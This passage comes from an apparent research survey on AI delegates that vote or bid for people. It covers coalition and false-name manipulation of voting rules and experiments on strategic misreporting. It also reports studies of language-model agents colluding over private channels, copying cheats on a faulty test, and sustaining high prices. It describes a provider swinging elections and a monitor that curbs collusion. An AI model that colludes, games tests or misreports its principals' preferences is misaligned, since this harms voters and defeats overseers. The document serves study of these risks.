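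Some coalitions also need information about how outsiders will vote. Arribillaga and colleagues call a group manipulation *obvious* if the members can recognise it without that information. Suppose three of five voters rank x last but split two to one between a and b. If they vote sincerely under plurality, with ties going to x, the other two voters can elect x. If all three vote for a, x can't win however the others vote. Under any rule that always elects an option with a majority of first places, a coalition of less than half the electorate never has an obvious manipulation, so it has to forecast the other ballots.

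### A provider as one large voter

A provider whose model fills in many ballots has most of what a coalition needs. Its delegates don't have to find, trust or inspect each other, because the provider decides how they all behave. For many purposes, the provider acts as one large voter with the added advantage of being able to split its votes among several options.

| Electorate | $\sqrt{n}$ | Share of all ballots |
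|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

A provider that serves 1% of voters passes the threshold in any electorate above 10,000. A provider with a fixed market share becomes more powerful in a close race as the electorate grows, even though each individual becomes less powerful.

Group strategy-proofness doesn't protect people from a disloyal provider, since it only rules out plans that benefit every member. In the lunch vote, four people favour milk, two favour wine and three favour beer. A provider that fills in one Frenchman's ballot can report milk instead of wine, which makes milk the median and therefore the winner, although he ranks it last.

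Delegates may cast coordinated ballots because they made an agreement or follow common instructions, or just because they are similar. To make an agreement, separate delegates have to communicate or read each other's code, and any of them may back out. Organisers can make agreements harder by blocking messages and by keeping ballots secret, so that nobody can check who followed the agreement.

Delegates can coordinate through common instructions from a provider without exchanging messages. The provider can give different delegates different tasks, as in the Borda election, and a principal can hardly withdraw her delegate from a plan she doesn't know about. To detect such a plan, an investigator would have to look at the provider's instructions and training.

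If the delegates are merely similar, there may be no plan to find. Under random dictatorship, similarity could help their principals. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites functional decision theory, which holds that agents should cooperate when their decisions are logically correlated, even if neither can influence the other. If a delegate is certain that its partner will reason identically, the only possible outcomes are 1.8 for both principals or 1 for both, so it names c to get 1.8. In the Borda election, two copies would need a distinguishing feature, such as a voter number, to divide the work.

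For mechanisms with payments, Green and Laffont suggest that organisers who know the coalitions in advance can treat each one as a single participant. The two people who reported €40 would then receive a joint bill of €30 for an option worth €10 to them, so they would do better to report honestly. Organisers could apply this to the users of one provider, though users who had never met would have to share a bill. Voting has no equivalent remedy, because merging thousands of people's ballots into one would take away their votes.

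Green and Laffont also mention their earlier proposal to ask only a sample of people, which makes cooperation difficult and unlikely. Sampling might also help against providers. Suppose a provider fills in 3% of a million ballots and moves them all from c to a, while everyone else votes for a or b at random. The other voters typically give a or b a lead of about 1,000, so the provider's 30,000 ballots make a practically certain to win. If the organisers draw 1,000 voters at random, the provider has about 30 ballots against a typical lead of about 30, and a wins about 83% of the time. However, the sample may choose an option the whole electorate wouldn't have, and each person in it has more to gain from lying alone.

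### One person with many delegates

A voter without allies may be able to invent some by opening several online accounts and giving each its own delegate and a plausible interview. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) calls a rule *false-name-proof* if no voter gains by submitting extra copies of her ballot.

The median rule fails this test even though it resists manipulation by coalitions of real voters. In the lunch vote, a German who adds four false ballots for beer raises beer's total to seven out of thirteen, and beer wins.

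Organisers would also like a rule under which nobody does better by not voting. Suppose a rule meets this requirement and is also false-name-proof, and a voter adds a copy of her ballot. She can't prefer the new result, because the rule is false-name-proof. She can't prefer the old one either, because a second voter with the same preferences would then do better by not voting. So the result must stay the same, and the number of people who hold a given ranking can't affect it. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no deterministic rule can meet both requirements and also treat all options alike.

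Lotteries offer little more. Vincent Conitzer showed in 2008 which lotteries still resist manipulation if voters can also submit several different ballots and all voters and options must be treated alike. With some fixed probability, such a lottery picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options and elects the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if they disagree. In the lunch example, the nine people disagree about every pair of drinks, so milk, wine and beer each win with probability 1/3 and the ballots have no effect. Organisers who want votes to count therefore have to verify that each delegate represents a different person. A provider can do this only for its own customers, so it cannot detect someone who has accounts at five providers.

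## Experiments on whether machines find profitable misreports

Impossibility and hardness theorems don't establish how often a given machine finds a profitable lie with the information it has, so we need experiments to measure this. Small elections are easy to score because a computer can recount the election with every ballot the machine could have cast and check whether the machine chose a good one.

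### Programs that see every ballot

In Toby Walsh's experiments, the programs had access to all the other ballots, and ties were broken in the manipulator's favor. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* tested instant-runoff with up to 128 voters and 128 candidates, using 1,000 elections for each setting. The program had to find a ballot that elected a randomly chosen candidate, or show that none existed.

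Walsh added shortcuts to the search by Conitzer and colleagues. His version abandoned a branch once the candidate it was trying to elect was eliminated, and stopped as soon as it found one ballot that would elect that candidate. With 128 voters and 128 candidates, the original search took almost two hours on average, and the new one took three minutes. When Walsh fixed the number of voters, each extra candidate added only about 0.8% to the work, compared with 62% in the worst case. The search became long only when there were many voters as well as many candidates, and in those elections a single ballot could hardly ever change the result.

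Walsh also used real rankings, including those of ten teams of scientists who ranked 32 trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft. Elections based on these rankings were just as easy. But he made the larger ones by sampling repeatedly from the same ten rankings and duplicating trajectories, so they are weak evidence about large real electorates.

Hard cases did turn up under the veto rule, where each voter votes against one candidate. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, studied coalitions whose members had votes of unequal weight, with three candidates and 10,000 elections per setting. If $n$ others have voted at random, the chance that $t$ manipulators can elect a given candidate is close to

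$$1 - \tfrac{2}{3}e^{-t/\sqrt{n}}.$$

This figure is 1/3 with no manipulators and about 75% when $t = \sqrt{n}$. It includes elections that the candidate would have won anyway, so it overstates how often misreporting helps.

Walsh found difficult elections only by constructing them. In these elections, everyone outside the coalition votes against its favourite, and the coalition has exactly twice their total weight, so it must cast exactly half its weight against each of the two rivals. With 20 manipulators, finding such a split becomes hard when the weights range up to about a million. Adding one voter who votes at random, with a weight similar to a manipulator's, makes the problem easy again. If that voter opposes one of the rivals, the coalition no longer needs an exact split, and if he opposes the coalition's favourite, no split works.

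### Neural networks that see only a poll

A delegate rarely sees the other ballots before it votes. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2025) tested how much a machine can learn to gain by misreporting when it has only poll-like information about the other votes. The study trained over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes, covering eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. These were simple networks trained only for this task, not language models.

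Each network received one voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information about the electorate, such as how many first places each candidate had, who would win each head-to-head vote, or only who would win if everybody voted honestly. It then chose a ballot. Its score was the voter's average gain over voting honestly, as a share of the difference in utility between her favourite and least favourite candidates. A network that always voted honestly would score 0, and misreports that left the voter worse off lowered the score. Holliday and colleagues also calculated the score of an ideal manipulator that knew every ballot.

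Borda was easy to exploit. Even small networks learned to do it knowing only who would win each head-to-head vote. In the Borda election with three voters, voter 1 would learn from this information that b beats everyone and that a beats everyone except b, which suggests burying b.

Instant-runoff resisted the networks much better, although the ideal manipulator gained more under it than under some other rules. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable rules overall. Minimax, also called the maximin rule, elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best. Split Cycle discards the narrowest majority in each cycle of majorities, then elects a candidate with no defeats left. Networks given only the winner under honest voting got 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant-runoff, but gained almost nothing or lost under Minimax and Split Cycle.

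Computational hardness doesn't predict these results well. A fully informed voter can manipulate Minimax with the same greedy procedure that works for Borda. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate, yet networks learned to manipulate it profitably under two of the three models that Holliday and colleagues used to generate preferences. In the third model, voters and candidates have positions on a two-dimensional map, and voters prefer closer candidates. Under this model, even the best networks couldn't profit from manipulating Nanson, Minimax or Split Cycle. Real political opinions probably resemble the map more than random rankings, so tests with random rankings may exaggerate the danger of manipulation.

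### A benchmark without model results

In June 2026, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published a benchmark for language models that act as voters. It has 600 elections, each with five voters, three to five candidates and one of five voting rules. The model receives its own true ranking, the four other ballots, the rule and the tie-breaking order. An exact oracle, a program that tries every ballot, has already found which ones would get the model a better winner. Such a ballot exists in exactly half of the elections.

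The benchmark presents each election with four prompts. The sincere prompt asks the model to vote according to its true preferences, and the strategic prompt asks it to get the best winner it can. The civic prompt reminds it that honest voting matters, and the expert prompt tells it to act as a specialist in social choice seeking the best achievable winner.

The two most important measures here are the *discovery rate*, which is how often the model finds a profitable lie when one exists, and the *false manipulation rate*, which is how often it submits a false ballot when no lie could help. A model that always lied could score well on discovery, but its false manipulation rate would be high.

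The paper reports no results for any language model, only baselines for interpreting scores. A ballot chosen at random succeeds in 22% of the manipulable elections and counts as a false manipulation in 93% of the others. An honest voter scores 0% on both measures, and the oracle scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

| Rule | How often a random ballot succeeds when some lie pays |
|---|---|
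| Instant-runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval (voters name every candidate they accept) | 18.7% |
| Borda | 12.8% |

Random ballots succeed most often under instant-runoff, the rule that was hard for the neural networks to manipulate. This is because the table includes only elections in which some misreport is profitable, and in those elections a fairly large share of ballots work under instant-runoff. A model that found 30% of the profitable misreports under instant-runoff and 13% under Borda would be doing no better than chance.

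Two features of the design could distort future results. The planned runs limit each answer to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which is very little space to compare up to 120 ballots in writing. Also, when no lie could help, the benchmark counts any departure from the true ranking as a false manipulation. Under plurality, a model that swapped its last two candidates in such a case would count as a manipulator, even though only first choices affect the result.

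### Matching markets and school choice

Researchers have tested language models in matching, where a central procedure assigns students to schools or workers to employers. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave five agents preferences over five possible partners and asked each to submit a ranking. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made lying as easy as possible. They ran on either Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off.

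Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for applicants. An "efficiency-adjusted" version gives them better matches by cancelling some priorities that block others without helping their holders, but it isn't strategy-proof. Random serial dictatorship, in which people choose in a random order, is strategy-proof and simple.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof? | Truthful reports, models | Truthful reports, people |
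|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The human figures come from earlier experiments, which used the same preferences and instructions as the models for the first two rows but different instructions for the last row.

Under the Boston mechanism, where applicants who rank a popular option first can lose their second choice as a result, the models often misreported their preferences. Those that did mostly fared at least as well as they would have if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, misreporting often left the agent worse off, even where a profitable misreport existed. The models could therefore exploit a simple mechanism but could not reliably exploit a complicated one. However, Hoshino and colleagues compared each result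 with one in which every agent was honest. Several agents may have misreported at once, so some of an agent's gain could be due to another agent's misreport.

In their explanations, the models sometimes named the mechanisms and their dominant strategies, which the prompts had left out. Some of their truthful reports may therefore come from textbook knowledge. They also misreported more when the same market was described as assigning jobs instead of schools. Gemini reported truthfully only about 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof mechanism in which applicants exchange priorities.

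### Lies that help nobody

If a mechanism is strategy-proof, a delegate that lies can only hurt its principal or make no difference. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) measured how often four older models, including GPT-4o, lied anyway in second-price auctions and deferred acceptance.

All four models bid less than the item was worth to them on average, although a lower bid doesn't reduce the price the winner pays in a second-price auction. Many of their explanations gave keeping a profit margin as the reason. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but GPT-4o's plans included it in 60% to 68% of cases whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. In deferred acceptance, the models put between 1% and 8% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Briefly explaining that a rejected applicant only moves on to their next choice cut the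 average error from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompting the models to think about what the other participants would do made their performance worse overall.

Newer models bid almost exactly what the item was worth to them, but some were sensitive to wording. When Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding the exact value to missing it by $8.70 on average, for items worth up to $49. It often derived the correct formula for a first-price auction, which was the wrong auction format, while GPT-5 did not make this mistake.

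Human reporting is a low baseline for judging AI delegates. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) reports that only 26% of parents submitted their true ranking under deferred acceptance, although about 88% of the participants had completed a quiz on the rules. A delegate that simply passed on its principal's ranking would prevent most such errors, but one that altered the ranking to try to get her a better result could reintroduce them.

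### Strategic voting or following the crowd

There is less evidence on voting itself. *PoliticalSim* (2026) describes simulated elections in which language-model voters saw the results of an earlier round and were told they could vote strategically to avoid wasting their vote. Without those results, the votes of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, spread over the equivalent of about four candidates. Removing the permission to vote strategically made little difference.

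Voters who abandon weak candidates after seeing a poll may be voting strategically or copying the majority. To tell which, we have to compare each vote with the voter's preferences. Suppose a voter ranks the candidates c, a, b, and the poll puts b slightly ahead of a, with c far behind. A strategic voter switches to a, while a conformist switches to b, her last choice. *PoliticalSim* suggests conformity for this model, since its votes depended much more on the poll than on the invitation to be strategic. A rise in votes for the front runners doesn't by itself show that a model has found a profitable misreport.

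### Reasoning in text and running code

A model that reasons in text has to apply the voting rule step by step, and one counting error can turn a profitable misreport into a harmful one. It can probably manage the greedy procedure for Borda with four candidates, which takes only a few additions. Trying all 120 rankings of five candidates under instant-runoff takes much more work, since each may need several rounds of counting.

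If a model can run code, copies the ballots correctly and programs the right rule, a short loop can do exactly what the benchmark's oracle does. The model should then find every profitable misreport and avoid unprofitable ones. The benchmark tests whether a model can do this in text, so a low score would be weak evidence about a delegate with a code interpreter. Code would also have prevented the arithmetic errors of the three models in Dube's bidding test that tried to correct for a disclosed cap, but it would not have helped Claude Sonnet 5, which calculated correctly for the wrong auction.

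A delegate's ability to run code also changes how we should read the neural-network results. The networks had to learn to choose a ballot directly from a poll, whereas a delegate could sample electorates that fit the poll, as it can with its own forecasts. At a million counts a second, trying all 720 rankings of six candidates in 10,000 such electorates takes about seven seconds. Holliday and colleagues note that such sampling is feasible if the poll gives only the candidates' order by first-place votes, but that detailed head-to-head margins may require a huge number of samples because few random electorates match them exactly.

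Comparing the networks with an ideal manipulator can't show how much a better method would gain, because the ideal manipulator knew every ballot. The networks may have done badly under instant-runoff because they learned poorly, or because a poll doesn't contain enough information for anyone to do well. Only in the second case would instant-runoff also resist a delegate that runs code.

### From five voters to five million

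Small synthetic elections are good tests of a model's skill at finding profitable misreports. A model that can't find the right ballot when it sees the other four voters' ballots is unlikely to find it from a vague forecast of how others will vote. For some rules, success should also carry over to large elections. Under Borda, for example, the calculation from the candidates' totals is the same however many ballots produced them.

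Half of the benchmark's elections contain a profitable lie because its designers selected them that way, so this share doesn't show how often delegates would have the opportunity elsewhere. In the plurality race with 10,000 other voters who split evenly at random, even a delegate that found every profitable lie would gain less than 1% of the time. The results from small elections apply most directly to committees and boards, where one vote often matters and members know each other's views.

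In large elections, the success of a misreport also depends on how accurately the delegate forecasts other voters' ballots. The benchmark doesn't test this because it shows the model every ballot. Holliday and colleagues limit the information, but their polls are always accurate. In both their experiments and the benchmark, only one voter manipulates and everyone else is honest. If many delegates use the same tactic, each may be responding to honest ballots that the others never cast, as happens when voters 2 and 3 both bury a in the Borda election.

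## Experiments on collusion among AI agents

Delegates that can find advantageous ballots separately can also look for them together. Agents have already coordinated in harmful ways outside the laboratory. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. Controlled experiments have so far studied agents in work teams, card games and markets, not elections, so how far their results apply to voting depends on whom the agents act for and what they gain from one another's help.

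### Two agents with a private channel

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of language models a common objective and tested whether two members would work against it. In one environment, each agent picks a software task from a list. The team earns points for finishing tasks, especially urgent ones, and loses points if an agent takes a task that doesn't suit it or two agents take the same task. The agents first discuss their choices on a public channel. The experimenters then add a private channel between two agents picked at random.

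Let $G(x)$ be the team's score when its members make the choices $x$, and let $x^*$ be their choices when nobody colludes. A coalition $S$ that chooses $x_S$ while the others choose $x_{-S}$ is *Δ-collusive* if

$$G(x^*) - G(x_S, x_{-S}) \geq \Delta,$$

so that it costs the team at least Δ points. Clumsy agents can also lower the score, so Nakamura and colleagues look at who benefits as well. They measure how many more points each agent could have earned by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. The *coalition advantage* is the average of these missed points among outsiders minus the average within the coalition. If the outsiders each missed 4 points and the pair each missed 1, the advantage is 3. Separately, a language model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

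Collusion is *prompted* if the experimenters tell the pair to maximise its joint reward, and *unprompted* if they add only the private channel and the pair still favours itself. The table compares both conditions with the same teams when they have no private channel.

| Change from a team without the channel | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
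| Collusion rating of messages rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The 11 models in the first row are weak evidence of unprompted collusion, because the count includes any increase, however small. If the channel made no difference and each model were equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 of the 19 would go up about one time in three. The average advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The average message rating rose more reliably, by 0.51, but the rating scale gives 2 points to mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one published example of an unprompted message, an agent claims an urgent task that suits it and, as a good colleague would, asks its partner to pick a different one so that they don't duplicate work.

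Results varied by model. GPT-4.1-mini gained a significant unprompted advantage over 50 runs, but Nakamura and colleagues had picked it for this longer test because it scored high in the first one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage even when prompted. Agents running on Kimi-K2 showed what Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They planned in their messages to collude but then chose actions that barely helped them, so someone who read only the messages would have overestimated the harm they did. This happened even when the pair chose first, before other agents could take the good tasks.

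In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, the prompted advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4 when a monitor read the private channel and reported coalition plans to the whole team. Election organisers could use such a monitor only if they ran the channel that the delegates used.

Voters want different things, so an election has no common score that everyone should maximise, and two voters who coordinate their ballots may be breaking no rule. Comparing the result with the one from honest ballots wouldn't always expose a coalition either. When voter 1 buries b in the three-voter Borda election, the delegates of voters 2 and 3 can agree that only one of them will bury a. This restores b, the honest winner, so the comparison would show no harm.

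### An openly unfair offer

Competing agents have more reason to form alliances than teammates do. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered players in four-player games either a private channel or hints for playing as a pair. They told players that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. A player who accepted named a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

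Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused.

| Model | Accepted channel | Channel alliance formed | Accepted hints | Hint alliance formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven other open-weight models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
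| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 formed few alliances because, when offered hints, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97% and 95% of cases respectively, and it turned them down. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always asked GPT-4.1 to share the hints, and GPT-4.1 agreed. The procedure also ended after one refusal, and an agent that could ask another model would probably have found a partner. A single refusing model therefore offers limited protection. In a large election, a coalition needs many ballots but can do without any particular one.

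Refusal also depended on the wording of the offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz left out the language about unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models followed a similar pattern.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
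| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The neutral offers are more relevant to voting. A company that sold a feature for coordinating ballots would hardly advertise it as unfair.

When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. The removed instruction is much like telling a delegate to get the best result for its principal.

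In a bluffing game called Liar's Bar, allied players acted on their plans, unlike the agents that planned to collude but did not. Players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and the next player may challenge the claim. When allies had a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. This part of the study used only four small open-weight models.

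The players in these games had no principals and competed for their own points, and the experimenters gave them the means to collude. A delegate would have to find allies whose principals wanted a compatible result, which is easy in a two-sided contest and harder when principals rank many options differently.

### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

Agents can also come to behave alike by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited working around the test, and an agent that couldn't finish the task properly was supposed to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it worked around the test to make its code pass.

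When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of each member's previous code, with code that passed the tests labelled as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These two groups may have differed in other ways, since cheats were more likely to appear on problems that made cheating easy. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. With no cheat in the record, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 17% and GPT-4.1 9%. A single accepted cheat raised these rates to 96%, 58% and 86% respectively. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The total of 20,111 counts each round as a separate model session, and about 80% of the sessions used GPT-5.6 Luna.

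In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This is contagion because the agents neither made a joint plan nor needed one another's help. Each worked on a private copy of the problem, and its code passed or failed regardless of what the others submitted. By contrast, each of the two voters who agree to name c under random dictatorship gains only if the other keeps the agreement. Persuasion by the cheater didn't explain the copying. When the cheater posted a message endorsing the cheat, 53 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 54 of 84 without the message.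 Among agents with no teammates, 30 of 68 cheated after reading only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the finding that they copied the same code much more often when it was labelled accepted than when it was labelled rejected. Vaid's other explanation is that the code shows agents how to pass a test that honest work can't pass, which would explain why most of them copied even rejected cheats.

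Contagion and agreements need different remedies. Blocking messages makes it harder for agents to agree on a plan, but it also stops warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater in an unlabelled record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after one warning.

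A committee that votes every month and publishes its ballots would give delegates a similar record. Suppose voter 2's delegate buries option a in the Borda election, and b wins. If voter 3's delegate copies this in the next vote, both bury a, and b ties with c, which all three voters dislike. Copying can therefore serve principals worse than an agreement between their delegates would. Publishing ballots lets principals check their delegates, but it also lets delegates copy each other.

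This example goes well beyond Vaid's evidence. His agents faced a broken test that they could not pass honestly, and the cheat worked no matter how many agents used it. Burying usually breaks no rule, and whether it works depends on the other ballots. A delegate that checks those ballots has reason not to copy the tactic once it stops working, but nobody has tested how often delegates would check.

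### Agents that set prices for firms

Pricing experiments come closer to delegation because each agent acts for a firm. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing firms a separate agent to set its prices and instructed the agents to maximise long-term profit. The agents saw each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages, and nothing in their instructions suggested colluding. They still quickly reached prices above the competitive level. A later version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2 and similar results in first-price auctions.

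The agents often wrote about the danger of a price war in their reasoning. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset some sessions and inserted reasoning about avoiding price wars from other sessions. The agents then charged more. Small changes to the instructions also affected prices, which were higher when the text repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit than when it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. A principal could therefore encourage collusion without intending to.

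Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how far high prices depend on the agents being alike.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
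| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Using models of different sizes hardly lowered prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Differences in goals and information lowered prices more. For elections, the result on data access gives some support to secret ballots, since delegates that can't see how others voted can't reward or punish them for it.

The number of agents may matter less if they can communicate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents. The agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they had no channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic treats this as collusion too, but doesn't report the matched price, and sellers with equal costs would also match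 prices under full competition.

The information agents see and how often they act can matter as much as which model they use. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a new price every period after reading both sellers' actual prices from recent periods. Agents that received a summary of their own results, and only occasionally updated a probability distribution over prices, moved towards competitive prices when they played each other. An inspector who checks only a delegate's model and instructions could therefore miss what makes it collude.

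Principals can also push their agents towards collusion. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a market for metal with five sellers and five buyers, in which the competitive price was $90. When the sellers' chief executive threatened in a message to shut down agents that didn't maintain healthy profit margins, the average trade price rose from about $90.50 to $96.30, but the sellers' total profit didn't clearly change. The agents in this test used GPT-4.1, an older model, and each condition had only a few trading sessions.

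Pricing agents keep prices high without communicating by learning from each round and responding in the next. Delegates in a one-off election cannot do this because there is no next round. Delegates on a committee that votes monthly could, but they would find it harder to notice that a partner had broken a tacit agreement, unless the organisers published the ballots. A price cut immediately affects a rival's sales, whereas a single ballot often does not change the result.

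### How alike delegates' reports are

Delegates built on one model may act together without copying or responding to each other. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started a software project at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In another, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all the agents adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

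Those agents had nearly identical instructions, whereas delegates receive different information from different principals, though this may make the delegates differ less than one would expect. Low and colleagues compared the opinions that agents wrote for different users in the same deliberation. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors a program assigns to two texts point in the same direction. Agents hosted outside the website, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, had an average similarity of 0.747, about the same as the website's own agents. Longer user profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. However, two texts on the same topic can score high even if they take opposite sides, so these scores don't measure how similar the agents' ballots would be.

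*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) found that agents' answers were more alike than people's in both direction and content. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that people's choices became less distinctive and less diverse when agents chose for them, although domain-specific agents generally preserved individual differences better.

Part of the reason may be that explaining yourself takes effort, as in the model by Chen and colleagues. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) argues similarly that when many users save effort by saying little, their results drift towards the AI's default. People with unusual preferences have more reason to explain them, which offsets some of the drift.

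This drift can change the result of a vote without anyone trying to manipulate it. Suppose five people vote on a number by the median rule, and their ideals are 20, 40, 60, 70 and 80. If each delegate moves its principal's ideal halfway towards a default of 50, the reports become 35, 45, 55, 60 and 65. The median falls from 60 to 55. Adding voters doesn't cancel this error, because every delegate shifts its report towards the same default.

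Researchers couldn't identify the cause from the ballots alone, since five people who really held those views would produce the same reports. To measure the drift, researchers would have to ask the principals to fill in their own ballots, then compare these with the delegates' ballots. Delegates that err independently would sometimes report too high and sometimes too low for people with the same views, while delegates with a common bias would tend to err in the same direction.

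## Studies and deployments in which AI delegates speak for people

A delegate's accuracy matters even under a strategy-proof rule. When the lunch party votes honestly between beer and milk, beer wins five to four. If one beer drinker's delegate mistakenly reports that he prefers milk, milk wins five to four.

Mistakes like this are common. In the experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the better of two kinds of agent predicted 74% of its principals' choices. If nine delegates predicted drink choices with the same accuracy and made their mistakes independently, beer would win only 58% of the time.

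A large electorate copes better with such errors. If 55% of a million people prefer beer and each delegate is right with probability 0.74, the expected share of ballots for beer is

$$0.55 \times 0.74 + 0.45 \times 0.26 = 0.524,$$

so beer still wins. This works only if delegates are as likely to mistake a beer drinker for a milk drinker as the reverse.

### Past choices against written instructions

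The 267 people in the experiment chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed sum or a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. The experimenters gave each person's choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another, and both copies predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. An AI's choice could determine a participant's bonus, so participants had a financial reason to inform it well.

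| What the agent knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

An agent that knew nothing about a person was right about their choices roughly two thirds of the time, because many people choose alike. Personal information raised accuracy by only six to nine percentage points. Giving the agent two of the person's earlier choices worked as well as giving it the written instructions, provided those choices came from the more difficult pairs.

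The last row shows that an AI could put nearly all the useful information into words, which suggests that people's instructions did worse because people left things out. The AI's descriptions averaged about 1,500 characters, while people wrote about 240.

Results differed widely between participants. The agent given their choices was more accurate for 46% of them and the agent given their instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. People who delegated their decisions to the agent with their instructions believed it was the better one, but on average it was worse for them. Those who picked the agent with their choices were right on average, but greatly overestimated its advantage.

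A principal could provide both kinds of information, but the result then depends on the model. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Two people with the same views and records could therefore get different ballots if they use different providers.

Lotteries are a narrow test. They have few features, and anyone can make 13 choices between them in a few minutes, but hardly anyone has a comparable record of choices about school funding.

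### Agents that argue for 746 people

Some delegates also argue for their principals before a group decides. Anthis and colleagues first tried this with simulated people and open-ended policy texts, but the agents agreed at the earliest possible point in every discussion. They then switched to a task in which each group had to divide an entire budget among four priorities on a topic such as AI and privacy, so more money for one meant less for another.

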